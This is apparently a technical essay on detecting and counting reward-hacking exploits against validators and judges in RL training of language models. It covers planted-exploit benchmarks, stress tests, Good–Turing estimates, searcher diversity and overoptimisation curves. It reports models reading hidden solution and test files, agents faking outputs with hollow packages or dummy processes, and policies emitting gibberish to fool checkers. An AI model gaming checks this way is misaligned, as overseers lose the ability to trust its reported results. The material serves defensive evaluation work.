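Human review is the usual standard for judging the other methods, but its cost limits how much anyone can label. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had three experts label 2,156 of 15,247 episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. The experts' agreement was 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the other 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an exploit when at least three of their six automatic detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this labelling method is circular and use only the expert labels to measure the detectors' accuracy.

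In a later paper, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tried to detect exploits by altering a response and scoring it again. The test makes five versions with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes another five that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract the key points. If D is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the content, the test calculates

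G = D / (D + C),

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. It flags the response when G is above a threshold, set at 0.6.

One legitimate summary had D = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G was about 0.35. A heavily formatted, repetitive response had D = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G was about 1.6. The paper states that G always lies between 0 and 1, but this is false when paraphrasing raises the score. If D had been 0.10 in the second example, G would have been −5 and the test would not have flagged the response, even though its formatting raised its score and its content did not.

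Akter and colleagues compared the full detection system with human labels on 1,200 examples, about 17 percent of which were exploits. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are exploits, and recall is the share of exploits that the system flags. The paper's headline figures of 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall match the best results among its eight combinations of task and judge, so they cannot be averages. Another table lists 71.7 and 75.2 percent for the full system, which is more plausible.

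That system combines the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks the correlation between judge scores and human scores. Removing the stress test lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.734 to 0.694. The stress test alone detected 76.4 percent of exploits that depended on format, but only 12 to 18 percent of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations. The correlation tracker detected 67 to 71 percent of those last three types, but it needs human scores.

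The paper also reports 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall for reinforcement-learning environments. The same figures appear in the 2025 paper, where they come from the six detectors. None of those detectors alters a response and rescores it, so the figures are not evidence that stress tests work in those environments.

### Planting an exploit and watching for it

A developer can avoid much of the labelling problem by planting an exploit and recording every use of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, they planted a file containing the solution, a bug in the rules, a file revealing the opponent's instructions, or a file whose text went straight into the opponent's input. One bug let players of Tower of Hanoi put a larger disk on a smaller one. A program recorded an exploit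 whenever an agent opened a planted solution or instruction file, wrote to the opponent's input, or used a planted bug.

Twelve language models used the planted exploits in an average of 17.2 percent of three-game runs. The average was 34.8 percent for bugs but only 3.8 percent for writing to the opponent's input. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, yet it used bugs in 28 percent of runs, so a test with only one type of exploit could have given the wrong impression of it.

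Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used the same method on 89 realistic terminal tasks. They put the official solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded every access to those files. They ran five models with five different prompts, collecting 2,225 attempts for about $2,500. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9 percent but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 59.8 percent.

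Roth and colleagues call their measurements "sound but not complete", because every flag records a real access but agents may also use exploits that nobody planted. However, an access is not always an exploit, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and never use it, as the earlier paper acknowledges. Roth and colleagues say the folder's note indicates that agents should stay out, but it only explains what the files are for. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Whether that counts as an exploit again depends on what the designer wanted.

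Planted exploits also don't directly show a validator's natural flaws. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models exploited 78 to 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the specification, but at most 2 percent of the coding problems on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often but the ImpossibleBench tasks least often.

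Planted exploits are probably more useful for testing a judge than a validator. A developer can give the judge records of attempts in which the agent is known to have used a planted exploit, then count how many the judge misses.

### When two attacks count as one exploit

The audit contains 3,632 exploit records but fewer distinct exploits, because many attacks rely on the same flaw. One way to decide whether two attacks share a flaw is to test whether a single repair stops both. If it does, they count as one exploit.

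Suppose a search finds 12 successful attacks on SETA task 1219, in which the agent must set up a virtual display. Five replace the query program with different scripts, four install hollow packages, and three run a dummy process in place of the display server. The number of distinct exploits depends on how the developer groups the attacks.

| Grouping | Distinct exploits |
|---|---|
| By exact commands | 12 |
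| By separate repairs to the checks on the query program, packages and process | 3 |
| By one repair that takes a real screenshot at each resolution | 1 |
| By a broad class, such as reliance on output that the agent can influence | 1 |

Grouping exploits by their commands is too fine, because every new script adds to the total and the search never seems to run out of exploits, although the developer has only three checks to repair. Grouping by broad class is too coarse. After seeing a fake query program, the developer may mistake the hollow packages and dummy process for repeats and not repair the checks they pass.

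The screenshot test also gives a count of one, but that count is right if the test stops all 12 attacks and the developer is going to use it. If the developer is going to repair the three checks separately, the right count is three. The rule therefore requires a repair that the developer has run against the recorded attacks.

The repair must also accept honest solutions. Otherwise, a validator that rejected everything would qualify as a repair, and any list of attacks would reduce to one exploit. The repair must also block slightly altered versions of an attack, or one exploit will again be counted as several. Many of the patches in the study by Liu and colleagues blocked only a plan's wording, so counting by those patches would have treated reworded plans as new exploits.

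Some attacks need two flaws at once. Suppose one attack uses hollow packages, another uses a fake query program, and a third needs both. Repairing either flaw stops the third attack, so linking any two attacks that the same repair stops would count all three as one exploit, even though neither repair stops them all. A better count is the smallest number of available repairs that together stop every attack, which is two here.

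The count should also refer to a single version of the validator, because a repair can create a new flaw. In the Astropy task, the attacker overwrote a comparison function that an earlier repair had added, so this exploit did not exist in the original validator.

Trying repairs on thousands of attacks takes a lot of compute, so a developer may want to sort them by description first. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write one sentence on why the validator had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then used a smaller model to sort the sentences into six types. In the largest type (32.9 percent of cases), a criterion required two things and the validator accepted just one of them. In another, a criterion required a list of items and the validator accepted a shorter list. Splitting such criteria into separate ones might stop both types, in which case they would count as one exploit. But the type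 in which the validator checked only the general topic (21.1 percent) may contain several flaws that need different repairs.

The weak validator made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these types of error reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics. They may be right, but they told GPT-5.4 not to mention the subject matter, which would make errors in medicine and science look more alike than they were.

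### When the judge shares the validator's blind spots

A judge's random misses have little effect on a count of distinct exploits. If the judge has a 30 percent chance of missing each attack, and five attacks use the same exploit, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. False alarms can distort the count more, because an honest but unusual solution may look like a new exploit that only one searcher found.

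The more serious problem is a flaw that neither the validator nor the judge can recognise. The judge misses every attack that uses it, so the exploit is never counted and nobody repairs the flaw. Adding searchers only produces more attempts that the judge labels as legitimate.

The rubric study contains a case of this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models from different companies compare responses from the original model with those from the medical policy trained on the strong validator. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when judging without it. The judges found the trained policy's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and little of it penalised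 errors or padding. Using judges from different companies did not correct for this while they all used the same rubric. The size of the reversal may partly reflect the instructions for judging without the rubric, which told the models to mark down responses that listed many items but got several wrong.

A judge can also share blind spots with the attacker. When Zeng and colleagues tested their repaired validators, GPT-5.6 Sol judged which attacks, including its own, were exploits. If it mistook one of its own exploits for honest work, the reported attack success rate would be too low.

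Labels are safer when they draw on evidence that the validator doesn't use, such as the real state of a machine instead of the agent's report of it. Human reviewers can also help. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, they confirmed far more of the attacks on one reward model than a language-model judge did. Some of their time is best spent on attempts that the judge has accepted. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 1,216 accepted attempts in the audit and found no exploits, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the judge had missed no more than about 36 exploits in all, provided the reviewers could recognise the ones it had missed.

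## How many searchers are enough, and how different they must be

A developer who can tell distinct exploits apart can count them to help estimate how many a search has missed. In small decision problems with known rules, a fixed number of policies gives an exact answer, so the developer doesn't need to estimate.

### An exact answer for small problems

A policy's average reward, as described earlier, is a weighted sum of its visit counts. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| visit counts, but they cannot all vary freely. The total count for each state has to match the ways of getting there:

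Σₐ F(s′, a) = I(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ F(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

Here F(s, a) is the discounted visit count for action a in state s, I(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor per step, and P is the chance that the action leads to s′. There is one equation per state, so |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) counts are free to vary. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policies' visit counts fill a space of exactly this dimension if the agent can reach every state.

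Exact returns on |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies determine the return of every other policy, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 31 policies. They must be in general position, meaning that no policy's visit counts can be calculated from those of the others.

In a small example from the same paper, an agent chooses at each step which of two rooms to occupy next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The formula requires three policies, so a developer could test "always choose the first room", "always choose the second room" and "stay put". The visit counts of a fourth policy, "always switch", equal twice those of the first policy plus twice those of the second minus three times those of the third, and the returns combine in the same way. Under one of the paper's reward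 functions, the three tested policies return 1, 3 and 1, so "always switch" must return 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, more than any policy the developer tested.

The returns have to be exact because the weights magnify errors. If each of the three measurements had an independent error of about 0.1, the error in the prediction would be about 0.4.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. Suppose every response has L tokens from a vocabulary of size A. Adding up the states at every length and applying the formula gives A^L policies, which is also the number of possible responses. The exact method therefore takes at least as much computation as scoring every response. Even 10-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 10⁴⁷ policies.

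The requirement of general position is still relevant to larger problems. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring the diversity of a set of policies by the dimension of the set's visit counts. By that measure, 31 seeds that all learn the same behaviour are no more diverse than a single seed.

### Exploits as species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is treated as a caught animal, and the path it takes through the program as its species. When testing a validator, we can treat each training run as the animal and the exploit it ends on as the species.

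The discovery curve plots the number of distinct exploits found against the number of runs. It usually rises quickly while runs find the common exploits, then flattens. Exploits found only once or twice provide most of the information about the undiscovered ones, which are probably rare too.

Suppose a developer does 40 runs, each producing at most one exploit. Six runs end in honest behaviour, and the other 34 produce 12 distinct exploits. Five of these exploits appear once, two appear twice, and the other five account for the remaining 25 runs.

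The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new exploit is f₁/n, where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of exploits seen exactly once. Here it is 5/40, or 12.5 percent. If we hide one of the 40 runs at random, the chance that its exploit is missing from the other 39 is exactly 5/40. The next run is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 40 runs instead of 39. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, but for 40 runs this allows a typical error of up to 16 percentage points.

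The Chao estimate uses f₂, the number of exploits seen twice, to estimate how many exploits there are in all. In its bias-corrected form, the estimate for S observed exploits is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 12 + (39/40) × 20/6 ≈ 15.

So about three exploits are probably missing. The older form that Böhme prints replaces the last fraction with f₁²/(2f₂) and gives about 18. With such small counts, a single run can also change the estimate a lot. If the 41st run repeats one of the exploits seen once, the bias-corrected estimate falls to 13.5, and if it finds a new exploit, the estimate rises to 17.9. Ecologists usually treat the Chao estimate as a lower bound, because no sample can rule out a large number of extremely rare species.

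Böhme also gives a formula for extending the discovery curve. If about three exploits are still missing, another 40 runs should find about 2.5 of them. The usual advice is not to extrapolate beyond twice the original number of runs.

If a run can end with several exploits, f₁/n estimates the number of new exploits in the next run, rather than the chance of finding any. If the search finds no exploits, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, however few runs there were. Böhme avoids this by counting all kinds of behaviour, not only the faulty ones. If 40 clean runs use several strategies, four of which appear only once, the chance that the next run uses a new strategy is about 10 percent. The chance of a new exploit should be no higher, provided that the grouping never puts an exploit together with honest behaviour.

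The estimate also depends on how the developer groups attacks. In the earlier example of 12 attacks on SETA task 1219, every attack uses different commands, so grouping by commands gives f₁ = 12 and an estimated 100 percent chance that the next attack is new. Grouping by the three separate repairs gives groups of five, four and three attacks, so f₁ and the estimated chance are both zero.

### How well the estimates work

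Böhme tested the estimates on a week of fuzzing an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Good–Turing estimate of the wait for a new one was about a minute and a half, although the last path had been found 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, the estimated wait had risen to 15 minutes, but the last path had been found only 31 seconds earlier. A developer who decided when to stop by the time since the last discovery would wrongly have been more likely to stop at 12 hours than at 24.

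The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the first was about 18 percent too high, although in theory it should have been a lower bound.

This is probably because the fuzzer changes its inputs in response to what it finds, whereas the theory assumes that the chance of finding each species stays the same. Such changes can also make the formula's predictions too low. Ten minutes into the campaign, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The formula predicted that this would rise to 71.7 percent over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent.

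Repairing the validator during the search breaks the same assumption, as the growing list of patches did in SocioHack, so the counts should restart with each new version. The estimates also cover only what the searchers can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

### When 40 runs are worth five

The 40 runs might consist of 10 seeds for each of four recipes, where a recipe is a combination of base model, optimiser and settings. They provide a fair amount of evidence about those four recipes but much less about a fifth, because runs with the same recipe tend to find the same exploits.

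Let p be the chance that a run finds a given exploit, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of successes among n correlated yes-or-no outcomes, which is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For n′ independent runs, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n′. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated runs are worth

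n′ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 40 runs are worth 40/8.8, or about 4.5. However many runs the developer adds, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, which here is five.

This effective number measures how precisely the runs estimate an average, which is not quite the same as their chance of finding an exploit. If 10 percent of runs find an exploit on average, 40 independent runs would all miss it 1.5 percent of the time, and 4.5 independent runs would all miss it 62 percent of the time. If the chance of success varies smoothly between recipes, following a beta distribution, and ρ is 0.2, 40 runs under one randomly chosen recipe would all miss it about 36 percent of the time. The effective number is too pessimistic here, but assuming independence is a much worse mistake.

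A developer can allow for this by treating each recipe as a single sample. Suppose that seven of the 12 exploits each appeared under only one of the four recipes. By the same Good–Turing reasoning, a fifth recipe with 10 seeds should add about 7/4, or 1.75, new exploits. Ten more runs spread over the old recipes would add about one. An estimate from four recipes is very rough, but it does measure what a new recipe is likely to add.

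### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Several recent studies have measured how similar language models' answers and judgements are. They did not compare the exploits that trained policies find, so they give only indirect evidence about ρ for a search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong answer, and an especially tempting exploit would likewise attract many searchers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

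Other studies have applied the formula for effective numbers to panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The first five judges provided 90 percent of the panel's effective votes, and changing the prompt or temperature made little difference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each, and they also tested frontier models.

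| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

For a search, the variety of ideas that models produce may matter more than their errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale it used. In 79 percent of cases, one model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

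Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even answers with different ideas typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

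Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models is more useful for thinking about exploits. About 80 percent compared time to a river, but the sample contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If exploits behave similarly, asking an attacker to list many different shortcuts before trying any may reveal some that repeated single attempts would miss. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. Kohli's result on prompts does not contradict this, because rewording a question with one right answer is different from asking for new ideas.

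### Seeds, optimisers or base models

Changing the seed seems to help least. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with GRPO, changing only the seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to the panel raised the panel's effective number of judges by just 0.11. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.985 between the weaknesses of models that share a base model, and 0.814 between those of models that share a recipe but come from different pretraining runs.

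Few developers can repeat pretraining. Those who can may need to change only the initial weights or the order of the data between runs, since *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying either one gave most of the benefit of combining several models.

There is little evidence about the effect of changing the optimiser. When Hossain and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, the average correlation between the judges fell only from 0.174 to 0.153, but they compared trained judges with untrained ones rather than comparing optimisers. The optimiser comparisons described earlier are also inconclusive.

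The case for changing the base model is stronger, though switching providers is not always enough. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), errors on knowledge questions had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) was almost the same as that between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel in the table has the highest effective number.

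Low correlation is not enough, because a searcher that fails at random is nearly uncorrelated with the others but finds nothing. Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, so weak members can add independence without adding much value. A reasonable order is to change the base model first, then the optimiser and settings, and the seed last. Ideally, the base models would differ in ability but all be able to make progress on the task.

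Judgement studies may also exaggerate how alike trained policies are. Reinforcement learning amplifies chance events early in a run, so runs with different seeds can end up far apart, as they did when one run in three found the Q*bert bug. A developer with enough runs should therefore measure ρ directly, separately for each exploit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that pooling items with different true answers makes an accurate model's repeated judgements look correlated merely because it gets both kinds right. Pooling common and rare exploits would inflate ρ in a similar way.

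### More runs or more kinds of searcher

Some exploits are simple and work on many tasks, such as overwriting a test file, and searchers with little in common can find the same one. Others are intricate, like the exact sequence of jumps that triggered the Q*bert bug, and few searchers find them. An intricate exploit may be rare because finding it takes luck under any recipe, in which case running more seeds helps. Adding recipes helps if the exploit is rare because only certain recipes can reach it.

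If a new recipe takes no more work to set up than a new seed, the developer should use a new recipe for every run. On average, this is never worse than repeating recipes and is often much better. In practice, a new recipe takes extra work. Suppose that setting one up takes the same resources as four runs, and that the developer has resources equivalent to 40 runs in total. The table gives the chance of missing three hypothetical exploits under different ways of using those resources.

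| Recipes × seeds | Simple: half of runs under any recipe | Needs luck: 1 run in 20 under any recipe | Needs the right recipe: half of runs under 1 recipe in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 0.4% | 66% | 43% |
| 5 × 4 | under 0.1% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 × 6 | under 0.1% | 29% | 42% |
| 2 × 16 | under 0.1% | 19% | 64% |

Every plan finds the simple exploit, so that exploit should not affect the choice. Among these plans, five recipes with four seeds each work best for the exploit that needs the right recipe, while two recipes with 16 seeds each work best for the exploit that needs luck. A developer who doesn't know which kind remains could start with the five-by-four plan and use the results to decide how to allocate the rest of the budget. More seeds are likely to find other exploits if many exploits each appear in only one run, but new recipes are a better use of the budget if many each appear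 repeatedly under only one recipe.

Simple exploits can still waste most of the search budget, because policies tend to converge on them. The developer should fix these exploits first and then search again.

### When to stop

A developer who checks the estimate f₁/n after every run and stops once it falls below a target may stop too early, because each check is another chance to see a low value by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure that is designed to remain valid however often the tester checks it. The paper compares this bound with Good–Turing by drawing repeated samples from 4,961 recorded sessions whose failure types are known, so the true chance can be calculated exactly at every step.

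A simpler approach is to separate the search from the final test.

1. Before starting, write down the list of recipes, the budget for each run, the labelling rule and the largest acceptable chance that a run finds a new exploit, say 10 percent.
2. Search and repair until f₁/n is below the target and the last recipe added has found nothing new.
3. Carry out a final batch of 36 new runs on the repaired validator, choosing a recipe at random from the list for each one.
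4. If the batch finds an exploit, repair it, return to the search and make the next final batch larger: 42 runs, then 49, and so on.

If each run has a true chance of 10 percent or more of finding a new exploit, the chance that 36 runs all find none is at most 2.3 percent. Later batches are larger because repeated attempts give the developer more chances to pass by luck. Each batch allows half the chance of error of the one before, which keeps the total chance of wrongly passing below 5 percent.

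Choosing a recipe at random for each run makes the runs independent samples from the whole list, so this calculation does not need ρ. It would need ρ if the developer ran nine seeds of each of four recipes and then drew conclusions about other recipes. For a stricter test, the developer can draw the final batch from a list of held-out searchers, which played no part in the search or the repairs.

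A team that can do only eight final runs should still do them. If all eight are clean, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another such run would exploit the validator is still 31 percent, and the team should publish that number instead of calling the validator safe.

### What to report

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety. They recorded each attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and they did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts was unclear. They also call for testers to fix attempt budgets in advance and to specify exact versions. A report on a validator search should include at least the following:

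- **Searchers:** the exact base models, optimisers, settings and prompts, and how the developer chose a recipe for each run.
- **Seeds:** the number for each recipe, including runs that crashed or found nothing.
- **Budgets:** the training steps, responses per step and attempts per task, and whether the developer fixed them in advance.
- **Access:** whether searchers could read the validator's code or see only its scores, and whether the prompt told them to cheat.
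- **Labelling rule:** who or what decided that an attempt was an exploit, and which repairs the developer used to group attacks.
- **Results:** the validator's version and a table of which runs found which exploits.

Readers can use the results table to recalculate f₁, f₂ and ρ, or to group the attacks differently. They need the number of runs to calculate how common an exploit could have been and still not have appeared. EleutherAI's account of its djinn experiments leaves that number out.

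The conclusion should also list the searchers it covers. If the final batch finds no new exploits, a developer could write that a run with a recipe drawn from that list, with the same budget and access, has less than a 10 percent chance of finding one. The batch gives no bound for searchers unlike those on the list.

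## What cheap tests and short runs predict about longer optimisation

Thirty-six clean runs of 400 steps do not bound what a policy will do after 4,000 steps. If long runs cost too much, the developer can extrapolate from short ones or test the validator without training a policy. Such evidence might show that an exploit exists, which exploit a policy will converge on in a longer run, or how much harm it will do. A test can predict one of these correctly without predicting the others.

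### Measuring optimisation pressure

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times more likely the response y has become. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses the current policy gives, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If every response the policy now gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

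For best-of-n sampling, a developer can calculate the pressure without running anything. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

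Best-of-10 therefore applies 1.4 nats, best-of-100 applies 3.6, and best-of-1000 applies about 5.9 (6.9 − 1.0). Beyond that, each further 2.3 nats takes ten times as many draws, so best-of-n soon needs too many to imitate a long training run.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula is only an upper bound. The true pressure can be far lower when a validator gives only 0 or 1. Suppose half of a policy's responses pass a test suite. Best-of-1000 then amounts to picking a random response that passes, which is a pressure of ln 2, or 0.7 nats, instead of the 5.9 given by the formula. More draws would add nothing, because the suite doesn't rank the responses that pass.

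### Smooth curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation pressure rises. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They trained other reward models, the validators, on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against them. Validator reward kept rising, while true reward rose and then fell.

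Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in true reward over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how fast true reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the validator's errors offset that rise. Both must be fitted to data, and they changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

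The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β ln d and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. Its gain returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

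Extrapolation is much riskier for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because the predicted peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. If a short best-of-n test gives an estimated ratio of 5, the predicted peak is at 6.25 nats, and a 10 percent error in the ratio moves it to between 5.1 and 7.6. If a short training run gives an estimated ratio of 3, the predicted peak is at 55 nats, and the same error moves it to between 30 and 99. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training, which is the part a short run measures best.

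Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws and found that it still held at 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that their reinforcement-learning formula also fitted models trained directly on preference pairs, with win rate in place of true reward. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a gradual decline is not guaranteed. If a reward model's extreme overestimates are common enough, a policy can reach any validator reward at a tiny KL divergence, with no gain in true reward.

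The evidence also comes mostly from learned reward models for text. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 validators for robot policies and describes the question of how far a policy can be optimised before its score stops tracking the task as "largely undeveloped" in robotics. A developer can reasonably expect true reward to peak at some point, but predicting where requires fitting α and β anew for each validator, which in turn requires some measure of true reward.

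### Late and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where behaviour changed abruptly. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, and varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with networks above a certain size blocked the ramp instead, so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast while the others waited. The flawed reward rose slightly and the true reward fell sharply, a drop that a curve fitted to the smaller agents would not have predicted.

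An abrupt change can also come late in a single run. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked the answers it rejected. Fine-tuning improved the small model's judgements on difficult cases. It accepted 62 percent of correct answers, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent.

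At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training problems to provide a reference score. The validator's reward agreed closely with this score for about 450 iterations. The reward then rose sharply, and the reference score fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. A developer who stopped at 400 iterations would have seen no problem, and the validator would have seemed improved. With the original small model as a second checker, the two measures did not diverge, and the best policy averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6.

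A jump like this can occur without any sudden change in training. Suppose an exploit always earns more than the alternatives, and each step multiplies its odds by the same factor. It then takes about as long to grow from one response in 10,000 to one in 100 as from one in 100 to one in two. If rewards are 0 or 1, the exploit changes the average reward by less than 0.01 during the first period, so the curves look flat.

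Real training is less regular than this, but the arithmetic suggests that a developer can make better use of the reference grades by reading the responses that the validator accepted and the reference rejected than by comparing averages. If the number of these responses that share a pattern grows from one in 1,000 to ten in 1,000, the averages will barely change, but the developer will have an early sign of the exploit.

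More seeds don't replace a longer run either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed reward and adds a learned correction. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then adjusts the correction to fit the preferences, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. The researchers tested this in environments used by Pan and colleagues, including a simulator where the policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The simulator's original reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

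The repaired rewards worked reliably for new policies with other seeds. With longer training than the repair had used, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but true reward eventually fell in the glucose simulation. A likely reason is that the preferences covered only behaviour that policies had reached within the original training length, so the reward had not been corrected for behaviour that appeared later. A team that plans to train for 1,000 steps should therefore do at least one test run of that length, even if it can then do fewer short ones.

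### Showing that an exploit exists

Fuzzing searches for exploits without training a policy. Ray wrote a program that turns simple tasks into wrong responses of known types. One type mentions the right number but ends with a different answer. Another is a tool call (a structured request to another program) with the right fields but the wrong values. A faulty validator and a stricter one both check each response, and any response that only the faulty one accepts is a candidate exploit.

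A separate test used a searcher whose only feedback was the reward and which drew responses from a fixed pool of templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all 200. It never found one against the stricter validators.

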